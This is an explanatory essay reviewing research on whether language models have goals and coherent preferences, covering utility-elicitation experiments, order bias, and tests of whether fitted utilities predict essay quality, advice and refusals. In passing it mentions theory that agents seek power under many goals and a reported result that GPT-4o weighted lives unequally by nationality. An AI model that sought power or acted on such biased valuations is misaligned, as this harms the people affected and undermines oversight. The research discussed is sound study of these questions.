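We take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance* when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believes that cold weather makes food scarce, and treating it this way helps us predict how bears will respond to a warmer climate. Interpretationist philosophers go further. They think a system really has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough to be best explained by them, whatever is going on inside it.

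Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models meet this condition. They find some evidence in economic games. In the ultimatum game, GPT-3 tended to offer more as the proposer after playing the responder. GPT-4 didn't change its offers in this way, but it asked for less as the responder after playing the proposer. Software agents built on language models provide better evidence. They break a task into parts, write code, run tests and revise their plans when something fails, and it is natural to explain this behaviour by what they want to achieve and what they believe about the code.

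Most of what an AI agent seems to want comes from the user's instructions. Agents that begin each session without memories of earlier ones also don't build up lasting beliefs. Training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's requests all influence an agent at once, so its behaviour might reflect a mix of habits more than a single set of desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability may be the most serious problem. A slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. They consider two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one instance wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that produces different behaviour in different conversations.

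If each conversation has its own agent, we can learn little about the next agent's goal from one conversation. The other reply, that the model wants to please the user, could apply across conversations, but it could also explain almost any answer after the fact. It helps a forecaster only if we can say beforehand which answer will please the user. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence isn't decisive, and suggest measuring how much rewording a game changes a model's strategy.

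They are more optimistic about evidence from inside the models. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a separate program to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Results like this could provide evidence about a model's beliefs that doesn't depend on its behaviour. But they don't reveal the model's goal, because a player trying to lose would also need to keep track of the board.

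### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

McGregor and colleagues formalise the intentional stance mathematically. They represent the beliefs and goal attributed to a system as a single imagined environment that sometimes signals success. The system fits this description if it acts in the best possible way to achieve at least one success.

McGregor and colleagues prove that every system fits some description of this kind. If a system's behaviour involves no randomness, some description even makes that behaviour the only optimal one, because any departure from it would make success impossible. Observing behaviour therefore can't distinguish agents from everything else unless we have a way to judge which descriptions are better. The researchers acknowledge that their framework doesn't provide one, and suspect that the answer may involve limits on memory and other resources.

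Their work shows another way to misread an agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters a room where action A brings a second success. If it fails, it enters an identical-looking room where only action B brings success. An agent that wants to succeed just once should take B, because a second success would add nothing. An observer who sees it take B may conclude that it believes it is in the second room, when it thinks this is only 10% likely.

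Other researchers have tried to measure how well the intentional stance fits. In 2018 Orseau and colleagues calculated the probability that a system is better described as an agent with a goal than as a device that simply responds to inputs, but they tested this only in small grid worlds. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use the fact that although any behaviour is optimal for some reward, some behaviours are optimal for many more rewards than others. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward at random and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. Their score for a policy is

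G = P(policy | random reward) / P(policy | random choice).

If the second method produces a policy three times as often as the first, the policy's score is 3. Someone who thought both methods equally likely beforehand would then be 75% sure that the policy came from a reward. The twitching robot should get a low score, since few rewards would make twitching worthwhile.

Xu and Rivera can't calculate this ratio directly for large systems, so they train a classifier to estimate it. They first tried this on 10,000 randomly generated toy worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The policies that looked most goal-directed tended to stay put less often and keep more states within reach. This fits earlier theoretical work on why agents would seek power under many different goals.

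They then tested a version of the idea on Llama-2-7B, an early open language model. They trained some copies to predict every token (a word or part of a word) in solutions to maths problems, and others to predict only one random token per solution. They treated the second kind of training as similar to giving rare rewards, which should favour planning ahead in the toy worlds. A classifier learned to use the copies' internal activity to identify how each had been trained, and could still do so for models trained on a different set of maths problems. This shows that the two kinds of training affect a model's internal activity differently, but it is much weaker evidence about goals, because predicting one random token doesn't obviously require more planning than predicting all of them.

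## Experiments that fit utility functions to language models' choices

The most direct way to test the descriptive reading is to ask a language model which outcome it prefers in each of thousands of pairs, and check whether one utility function fits the answers. A function obtained this way is called an *elicited utility*. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Utility Engineering*, and concluded that language models have coherent preferences and that larger models have more coherent ones. Studies from 2026 support part of this conclusion and contradict other parts.

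### From answers to a utility function

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Models don't always answer the same way twice, so the researchers asked about each pair ten times in each order. If a model chose the kayak over a horse in 14 of 20 answers, they recorded a 70% preference for the kayak.

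500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the researchers started with a random selection of pairs and fitted a first set of utilities. They then asked mostly about pairs whose utilities seemed close and whose outcomes they hadn't compared often.

They fitted the utilities with a *Thurstonian model*, which gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities with a mean μ and a variance σ². In each choice, the agent behaves as if it drew one value from each outcome's curve and took the outcome with the higher value. The probability of choosing x over y is then

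P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.36, and the horse has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.64. The means differ by 0.6 and the square root is 1, so the probability of choosing the kayak is Φ(0.6), or about 73%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded percentages.

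Some set of numbers will always fit best, however chaotic the answers are. So the researchers held back some of the pairs and checked how often the fitted utilities predicted which outcome the model had chosen more often. Shah's recipe for a utility function would fail this test because it can't predict choices nobody has seen yet.

The accuracy of these predictions rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. The experiment tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best models of 2024.

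The researchers could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity while it read a single outcome, and more accurately for larger models. This suggests that the model represents something like the value of an outcome even without another outcome to compare it with. But the same method might work on a model that only represented how good most people would find the outcome.

### Cycles depend on how close the options are

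To test transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated the chance of a cycle like the taxi passenger's. It was below 1% for the largest models. Two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three outcomes are cycles, so the chance would be 25% for a model that answered each comparison at random.

This is a big difference, but the rate of cycles depends heavily on which outcomes are in the set. Suppose a model's answers come from a Thurstonian process, and three outcomes are equally spaced in utility with equal variances. If the model picks the better of two neighbours 98% of the time, its answers to the three pairwise questions will form a cycle about 0.04% of the time. At 60%, the figure is about 22%. An asteroid strike, a kayak and a fall in poverty are far apart in utility, so even a fairly noisy model should rarely produce a cycle.

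In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested outcomes that are much closer together. They took outcomes from the earlier experiment and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. GPT-5.5 then judged the order of the steps, and the researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed their checks. They compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each.

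A model that prefers a 10% fall in poverty to a new park should also prefer a 20% fall to the park. At each higher step of a ladder, the model should never become less likely to choose the ladder's outcome over a given statement. Each model produced 3,000 sequences of seven percentages, which give its likelihood of choosing the ladder's outcome at each step. Across 16 model configurations, the percentages never fell in an average of 59.5% of sequences. The best result was 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning on.

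When the models had to choose between two steps of the same ladder, they chose the higher, better one 97.3% of the time on average. But a model might prefer step 5 to step 4, step 4 to some statement about religion, and that statement to step 5. Such cycles were very rare in the earlier experiment.

The results also didn't improve steadily with model size. With reasoning off, 54.1% of GPT-5.4 Mini's sequences never fell, compared with 41.3% for the larger GPT-5.4. This is only weak evidence about size, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones. Results varied by subject too. Models without reasoning averaged 68% on outcomes about life and species but 38% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training texts.

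One small dip is enough for a sequence to fail, so the 59.5% figure overstates how erratic the models are. On average, a curve that never falls could account for about 93% of the variation within a sequence. For about 95% of ladders, a step's position on the ladder also helped predict choices the researchers had held back. A noisy utility function would produce much the same pattern.

But the test is lenient in another way, because a flat sequence passes. If a model prefers a statement to all seven steps, the percentages can't fall. Opus 4.6 had unusually flat sequences, so it did well on this measure but had the smallest share of sequences with a clear upward trend.

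### Models that reason before they choose

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning, meaning text that the model writes for itself before answering. The table shows the share of sequences that never fell and the share with a statistically clear upward trend.

| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
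|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the first measure for five of the six models, and by a lot for the three versions of GPT-5.4, but it lowered the second measure for all six. Part of the improvement may therefore come from flatter sequences, in which a model that reasons settles on either the ladder's outcome or the other statement and keeps that choice at every step.

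In separate tests, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) also found that models from several families satisfied the four axioms more often when they reasoned first. *Sparks of Rationality* describes the questions used for each axiom, some of which stated a goal while others left the model to decide what mattered. Tak and colleagues think it makes little sense to estimate utilities for models that don't reason, since these often fail basic requirements.

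They then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When it chose between a sure payment and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure payment. It weighted payoffs by their stated probabilities and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains. But it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, as people do with Ellsberg's urn.

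Such tidy choices are hard to interpret. Reasoning may help a model apply preferences it already has. Or the model may treat the question as a maths problem, multiply the prize by the probability, and give the textbook answer. A person who did this in an exam might not gamble that way with their own savings.

### Utilities for lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models' utilities match expected utility. They asked models to compare lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, with other options. They used these comparisons to fit a utility to each lottery, then checked it against the average utility of the lottery's prizes, weighted by probability. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $100 has a utility of 1, this lottery should have a utility of 0.5. If the fitted value is 0.6, the gap is 0.1.

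The average gap between a lottery's utility and the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes was smaller for more capable models. This was also true for lotteries with no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

However, a model could have a gap and still satisfy every axiom, because the Thurstonian scale differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They derived utilities from choices between gambles, while the Thurstonian scale depends on how consistently a model chooses one option over another. In the example, the model ranks $100 above the lottery and the lottery above nothing, and a utility of 0.5 for the lottery fits this ranking as well as 0.6 does. A small average gap also doesn't rule out Allais's pattern,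 which depends on small differences between particular lotteries.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied risk with a narrower set of choices. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models answered with one letter and no reasoning.

Buchanan and Foster could read the seven open models' preferences from their token scores instead of inferring them from repeated answers. A language model gives every possible next token a score, which anyone with a copy of an open model can see. The probability of each token is proportional to the exponential of its score (at the standard setting for randomness). Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to model noisy choices, with utilities in place of scores, but they have to estimate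 a person's utilities. For the proprietary models, Buchanan and Foster mostly had to count answers.

Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk to one that was worse on both counts. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1.000 for four of the models. The researchers then fitted

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. All 12 models were risk averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

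This difference is large enough to change which portfolio the formula predicts a model will choose. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. With Qwen's β, V is about 5.2 for the first and 6.9 for the second, so the formula predicts that Qwen will choose the riskier portfolio. With Ministral's β, the values are about 3.0 and −1.4, so it predicts that Ministral will choose the safer one.

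The risk-neutral Qwen3-4B in the other study reasoned before answering, but it also faced different questions, so we can't credit reasoning with the difference.

### When the order of the options decides the answer

Many models favour one of the two letters that label the options. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It always took the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and always took the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They argue that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference for each option, which made the fitted utilities more accurate for a wide range of models.

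But the improvement fits another explanation equally well, which is that the model has a bias towards A that decides close choices. Averaging would cancel out that bias too. Buchanan and Foster's method shows how the two explanations come apart. Suppose the score for A is 8 points above the score for B when portfolio x is option A, and 6 points above it when x is option B. The model answers "A" more than 99% of the time in both cases, so anyone counting its answers would call it indifferent. But half the difference between the two leads is

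(8 − 6)/2 = 1,

which is a preference for x, and the remaining 7 points are a bias towards A. Without that bias, the model would choose x about 73% of the time.

GPT-4o could also have a preferential gap between the money and the car. If it were indifferent, an extra $10 would settle the choice, but with a gap it might not. The amounts in the example are too far apart to tell. Prompts that require an A or a B can easily hide such gaps, because the model has no way to decline. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, while Buchanan and Foster measure how much probability a model puts on the permitted letters. Neither measure can distinguish indifference from an inability to compare the options.

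Buchanan and Foster measured the bias by offering models two identical portfolios. A score of 1 means that both letters were equally likely, and 0 means that the model always chose the same one. They also tested the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which is a different condition from the independence axiom. They added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, and checked whether the odds between the original two changed. Here are the scores of five models:

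| Model | Transitivity | Identical portfolios | Irrelevant alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

A model would score 0.122 in the last column if the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. A score of 0.920 corresponds to a change of about 17%.

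Choosing the same letter every time does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but when they are nearly identical, the order in which they are listed may decide which one an investor gets. The last column is a problem for anyone who infers the strength of a preference from a model's scores, but it isn't necessarily a violation of expected utility theory. The theory requires the ranking of the two portfolios to stay the same, but doesn't constrain the odds of choosing each one. Buchanan and Foster found that the ranking was fairly stable while the strength of the preference was not.

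Whether these models are coherent therefore depends partly on what we count as noise. Researchers who average over both orders cancel out the order bias and measure the preference that remains, which is reasonable if they want to know what the model values. But when a user asks once, with the options in one order, both the preference and the bias affect the answer. A forecast of what the model will choose has to include both.

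### Asking for amounts instead of choices

If the order of a model's preferences is stable but their strength is not, the model should answer questions about amounts less consistently than questions about which option is better. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for dollar figures. Each prompt described a traveller or tenant, such as someone who mainly wants a cheap flight, and the model estimated what that person would pay. The results therefore show how consistently models estimate other people's preferences, not the models' own.

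The researchers asked the model for the same information in two ways. They asked for the most the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also presented two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. Suppose the model thinks someone would pay at most $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and $450 for flight Y, which costs $320. X is then worth $100 more to that person than it costs, and Y is worth $130 more. Raising Y's price by $30 would make the person indifferent, so the model should answer $30 to the second question.

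Ford and colleagues divided the questions into nine groups, each with one kind of product and one description of a person, and asked each question 15 times. For five of the six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no set of utilities could explain the average answers in any of the groups. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, the same was true in four of the nine groups.

With enough data, a statistical test will detect even trivial inconsistencies, so their size matters more than whether a test detects them. For flights and apartments, the typical error of the best-fitting utilities was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price. For hotels it was between 18.9% and 44.9%, but the hotel questions covered only three kinds of room, so three utilities had to fit 23 average answers.

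Models' answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. So a model that gives inconsistent amounts will still usually favour the same offer under both kinds of question. The study assumed that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they spend, which may not be true of someone on a tight budget. It did not test people, who might be just as inconsistent.

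These problems with amounts cast doubt on the most widely quoted result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues didn't get this ratio by asking for it. They fitted a curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives in each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

and calculated which numbers had equal utility. The logarithm makes the ratio sensitive to small errors. If a is 0.5 for both countries, moving one curve up or down by 0.35 doubles or halves the ratio. The model's ranking of the countries may be fairly reliable even if the ratio isn't.

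### Whether preference training explains the results

Developers train chat models partly by having people, or other models, judge which of two answers is better. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed et al., 2026) traces this practice to an economic theory that people's choices reveal their values. In one common method, developers fit a reward function that gives each answer a number, much as Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a utility, and then train the model to produce answers with high rewards. A utility function that researchers later find in the model's choices may simply be a product of this training.

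Training can change the preferences that a language model's choices reflect. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios as if β were 0.0045, then estimated a β of 0.00456 from portfolio choices outside the training data. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new pairs of options rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

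It is harder to show that ordinary preference training produced the coherence in the original experiment, because all the models listed for it were chat models. Ajayi and colleagues did test a version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text. In that version, 10.1% of sequences never fell, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. However, they scored the two versions differently. For the finished model they used counts from 20 answers, which often tie. For the text-only version they used exact probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

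The text-only version also had a clear upward trend in 87.4% of its sequences, slightly more than the finished model. A rough sense of which outcomes are better therefore seems to come from learning to predict text, and later training may make the choices more consistent. To check this, researchers would need to give the same model the same test before and after preference training.

A utility function can accurately describe a model's choices even if it comes from training. People's preferences have causes too, such as their upbringing. But if training explains the coherence, these experiments give little support to the idea that capable systems become coherent on their own to avoid being exploited.

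Buchanan and Foster's training runs are a small piece of evidence against that idea, because learning a utility function did not make the models consistent in other ways. Their first method concentrated on matching the target utility function, and the models matched it closely. But the models' scores on the irrelevant-alternative test fell from 0.920 to 0.587 for one target and 0.355 for another. The scores rose to 0.800 and 0.948 after the researchers also penalised this kind of inconsistency.

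### What an elicited utility shows about goals

In all these tests, models chose between descriptions, and nothing happened as a result. An elicited utility therefore summarizes a model's answers. This summary is fairly stable in some respects. GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them or put a long software task before them.

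Other changes to the prompt do affect the model's choices. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to feel fear, it almost stopped gambling, even when the gamble was much better than the sure payment. Mazeika and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various politicians, using prompts that began with sentences like "You are Joe Biden." The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The same network can therefore produce many different sets of utilities, and one sentence can switch between them. Without such a sentence, the experiment measures the preferences of the character that the model plays by default. These are useful to know because most users meet that character, but a good fit doesn't show that the network has a goal it would keep while playing someone else.

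In one test, Mazeika and colleagues examined whether models value some things as means to ends. They wrote 20 short scenarios in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result. For example, working hard makes a promotion more likely. If a model values hard work as a means to promotion, its utility for working hard should depend on how likely hard work is to lead to promotion. The utilities of larger models fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with absurd ones, such as hard work making promotion less likely. So the utilities reflect how the world works. But a model could also have picked this up from texts that describe both hard work and promotion as good, without planning to achieve anything.

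A forecaster can use a utility function fitted to a model's choices to predict how the model will answer similar questions under a similar prompt, especially when the options differ widely in utility. Using it to predict what the model will do when nobody is asking about its preferences requires evidence, from tests outside the choice task, that it also predicts behavior there.

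## Experiments on whether fitted utilities predict other behaviour

If a language model has goals, they should affect more than its answers to questions about its preferences. Someone who wants to save giant pandas will pick pandas in a survey, and will usually work harder for a panda charity than for a cause they dislike. *Transfer* means that a utility function fitted in one setting predicts behaviour in another.

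Predicting other behaviour is a harder test of the descriptive reading than predicting held-out choices. Mazeika and colleagues' held-out pairs came from the same questionnaire as the pairs they used for fitting, with the same wording and the same two permitted answers. Fitted utilities should predict these choices well if the model has a goal, but also if it has only learned from its training texts which outcomes sound better and uses this knowledge only when asked to compare two outcomes. To tell these cases apart, we have to give the model a chance to bring about an outcome without asking which one it prefers.

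A failed transfer test can be hard to interpret, because a utility function doesn't by itself predict how hard an agent will work. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning a prize by Δp and costs the agent c, measured in units of utility. An expected-utility maximiser will make the effort if

Δp × [u(prize) − u(no prize)] > c.

So we also have to assume that the agent believes the prize is real, thinks effort will help, and isn't too averse to effort. If c is zero, the agent will work equally hard for any prize it wants, large or small.

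### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes fell into four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting different policies. The 28 rankings, one for each model in each domain, had a mean held-out accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

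Each model then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one example, the model had to argue for replacing street parking with bike lanes, and a win would save 60 giant pandas.

For each comparison, the model wrote one entry when the sponsor offered an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and another when the sponsor offered one from the bottom third. The two prompts were otherwise identical. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing what the sponsor had offered. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and domain, or 8,400 in total.

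If the outcomes made no difference, the high-utility entry should win about half of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. It won 51.2% (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Zhou and Ackerman also found no reliable advantage for the high-utility entry in any of the 28 combinations of model and task when they examined each separately.

The table shows this result and several others. Each figure is the percentage of decided comparisons that the first-named entry won.

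| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility v. low-utility outcome | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| High-utility outcome v. children's hospital | 45.3 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 49.0 | 48.6 |
| Told to make an effort v. not told | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| "World-class" writer v. "skilled" writer | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
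| Harmful outcome v. no outcome | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

The judges reached a decision in only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-utility outcomes, or about 138 for each of the 28 combinations of model and task. With that many decisions, the high-utility entry would have had to win roughly 64% of the time to pass the study's threshold, which is strict because it allows for 28 tests. The separate results could therefore easily miss a small effect. The overall figure is better evidence, and it suggests that any average advantage for high-utility entries is at most a few percentage points.

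### What the controls rule out

A null result would mean little if the judges couldn't recognise better work or the models couldn't produce it. To test for these problems, Zhou and Ackerman offered the same outcome, funding for a children's hospital, in two prompts and told the model in one of them to take the greatest possible care. The entries written with this instruction won 76.8% of decided comparisons, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. They were also longer, by 17 words for essays and 66 for incident reports. Offering a high-utility outcome instead of a low-utility one added 0.3 words to essays and 1.6 to incident reports.

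The researchers had looked for tasks on which telling the models to try hard would raise scores, so it isn't surprising that the instruction worked. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, their own post about the study, they began with standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, but the instruction didn't raise scores on those. Because it did work on the writing tasks, they are a fairer place to look for an effect of preferences.

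The effort instruction also shows that the models weren't already working at full effort. Yet without that instruction, their work for high-utility outcomes was no better than their work for the children's hospital. A children's hospital is itself a good cause, so Zhou and Ackerman also used a competition in which the sponsor offered nothing. Entries written for higher-utility outcomes were no more likely to beat entries written for nothing, even when the prize was saving 1,000 people.

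This last comparison deals with an objection to the main test. A maximiser whose utility doesn't fall with effort would work equally hard to save one panda or 60, so comparing its effort for those two prizes would reveal nothing about its preferences. But it should work harder for either prize than for nothing, unless it was already doing its best.

The models do respond to what the sponsor will fund. To check whether they had ignored the sponsor or didn't believe the offer, the researchers offered outcomes that developers have probably trained models to reject, such as research on biological weapons that target ethnic groups. After the researchers removed refusals, entries written for these outcomes won only 40.5% of decided comparisons against entries written when nothing was offered. According to the post, models that reasoned before writing rarely expressed doubt about the offer, and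 reasoning didn't make them write better essays for high-utility outcomes.

These checks make disbelief less likely but don't rule it out. A model trained not to help with weapons may write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it thinks the sponsor exists. The controls also show only that a harmful outcome can make the work worse, not that the promise of a good outcome can improve it. Telling a model to try hard or calling it "world-class" did improve the work, but these are instructions about how to write.

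The harmful outcomes also complicate the study's conclusion. The models would presumably rank biological weapons very low if asked, so in this case a preference probably would have predicted their behaviour. The main test gave weak evidence of the same pattern. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest differences in utility, the high-utility entry won 57.3% of the time, which the post attributes to the policy domain, where the models seem to have done worse work for policies they ranked low. Overall, though, larger differences in utility didn't reliably lead to more wins. Models may do worse work for outcomes they have learned to reject without doing better work for outcomes they rank highly.

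Writing quality may also be the wrong measure. Zhou and Ackerman also tested mathematics, coding and image generation, and found no reliable advantage for high-utility outcomes. On one coding benchmark, the models solved 57.7% of problems for a high-utility outcome, 59.5% for a low-utility one and 57.3% for no outcome. But the effort instruction hadn't raised scores on this benchmark either, so these results are weak evidence about motives. Nearly all the tasks measured how well a model did an assigned job and didn't let it decide whom to help or what to recommend.

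The remaining explanation is that the models have no motive to bring about the outcomes they rank highly. This fits the results well, at least for these models and writing tasks. The post goes further and suggests assuming, until someone shows otherwise, that language models have no desires. That is a reasonable starting point for research, but the study left out the most capable models because of the cost.

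On the descriptive reading, the fitted functions accurately describe the questionnaire answers but not the essays, much as Dekel and Lipman's model of a man's insurance choices can fail to describe his behaviour at poker. On the normative reading, a model that really preferred the pandas to live and could improve its essay without giving anything up would be making a mistake if it didn't.

### Advice, refusals and performance

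Preferences predict some kinds of behaviour much better than others. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute studied five unnamed leading models. They asked each model to compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and, separately, to rank 36 of them. The rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

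In new conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to. The models' advice closely followed their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also more often refused to give advice when they liked the recipients less. Nobody had told them to follow their preferences, but the question about two recipients said the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to.

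Slama and colleagues then tested whether models perform better for recipients they prefer. They gave each model yes-or-no questions about short passages, taken from the BoolQ dataset, and told it that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear pattern. The effects were small. One of the first two models was 88.9% accurate for the least preferred recipient and 89.5% accurate for the most preferred.

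The researchers also gave the models 53 general assistant tasks and 16 computer security challenges, in which they worked over several steps, running code and searching the web. None of the models did significantly better for its five favourite recipients than for its five least favourite. But with so few tasks and recipients, the study could have missed a small difference.

Advice about donations is only a modest test of transfer, because "Which should I give to?" is nearly the same question as "Which do you prefer?" Refusing differs more from stating a preference, but its correlation with preferences could have another cause. A model trained to stay neutral on controversial subjects might both rank a controversial organisation low and decline to recommend it, without the ranking influencing the refusal. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish causes.

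The paper suggests two possible reasons for the weak effects on performance. Training models to be helpful may override their preferences, which might then have more effect where this training is weaker. Or the preferences may be learned associations with little influence on anything a model does. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and it kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so it provides little evidence about deliberate pursuit of a goal. Even a learned association can affect users, though, because one of these models will probably recommend the charities it prefers when someone asks where to donate.

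### Stated values and described actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compares the values that models state with the actions they choose. Its test, ValueActionLens, covers 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings that each combine a country with a topic like work or religion. For every value and setting, the researchers generated one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, making 14,784 actions in total. They asked seven models how much they agreed with each value and, separately, which of the two actions they would take.

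The models' statements and actions conflicted in between 14.3% and 19.2% of cases. The study's main measure makes the gap look larger. Its F1 score is

F1 = 2B / (2B + M),

where B is the number of cases in which the model rejects the value both in words and in action, and M is the number of conflicts. Cases where the model supports the value both times don't count. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18, although their conflict rates were 15.5% and 19.2%.

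It helps to compare these rates with chance. The models supported a value in roughly 70% to 80% of their answers. If a model did so 75% of the time in each task, with no connection between the two, its words and actions would conflict in

2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5%

of cases. So what a model says about a value does help predict which action it will pick, but it is far from a reliable guide.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a weaker connection. They wrote 1,225 pairs of questions. In one pair, the first question asks whether children should learn to compete or cooperate, and the second asks what a summer camp counsellor would organise for a group of children. Across 12 models, the share of pairs with matching answers ranged from 49% to 76%, with GPT-4 Turbo highest. Random answers would match 50% of the time. These models are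 old, and the low scores for the small ones may not apply to current systems.

Some of the mismatches may not be inconsistencies. The first question in one pair is whether making your parents proud has been one of your main goals in life. The second is about a young professional whose parents hope they will accept a particular job. A model has no parents, so it could truthfully answer "no" to the first question and still choose the job when playing the professional.

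Xu and colleagues provide better evidence from training experiments. They trained models to reverse their answers to one type of question, then checked whether the answers to the other type changed too. If a single set of values produced both kinds of answer, changing one should usually change the other, but the effects were weak and unpredictable.

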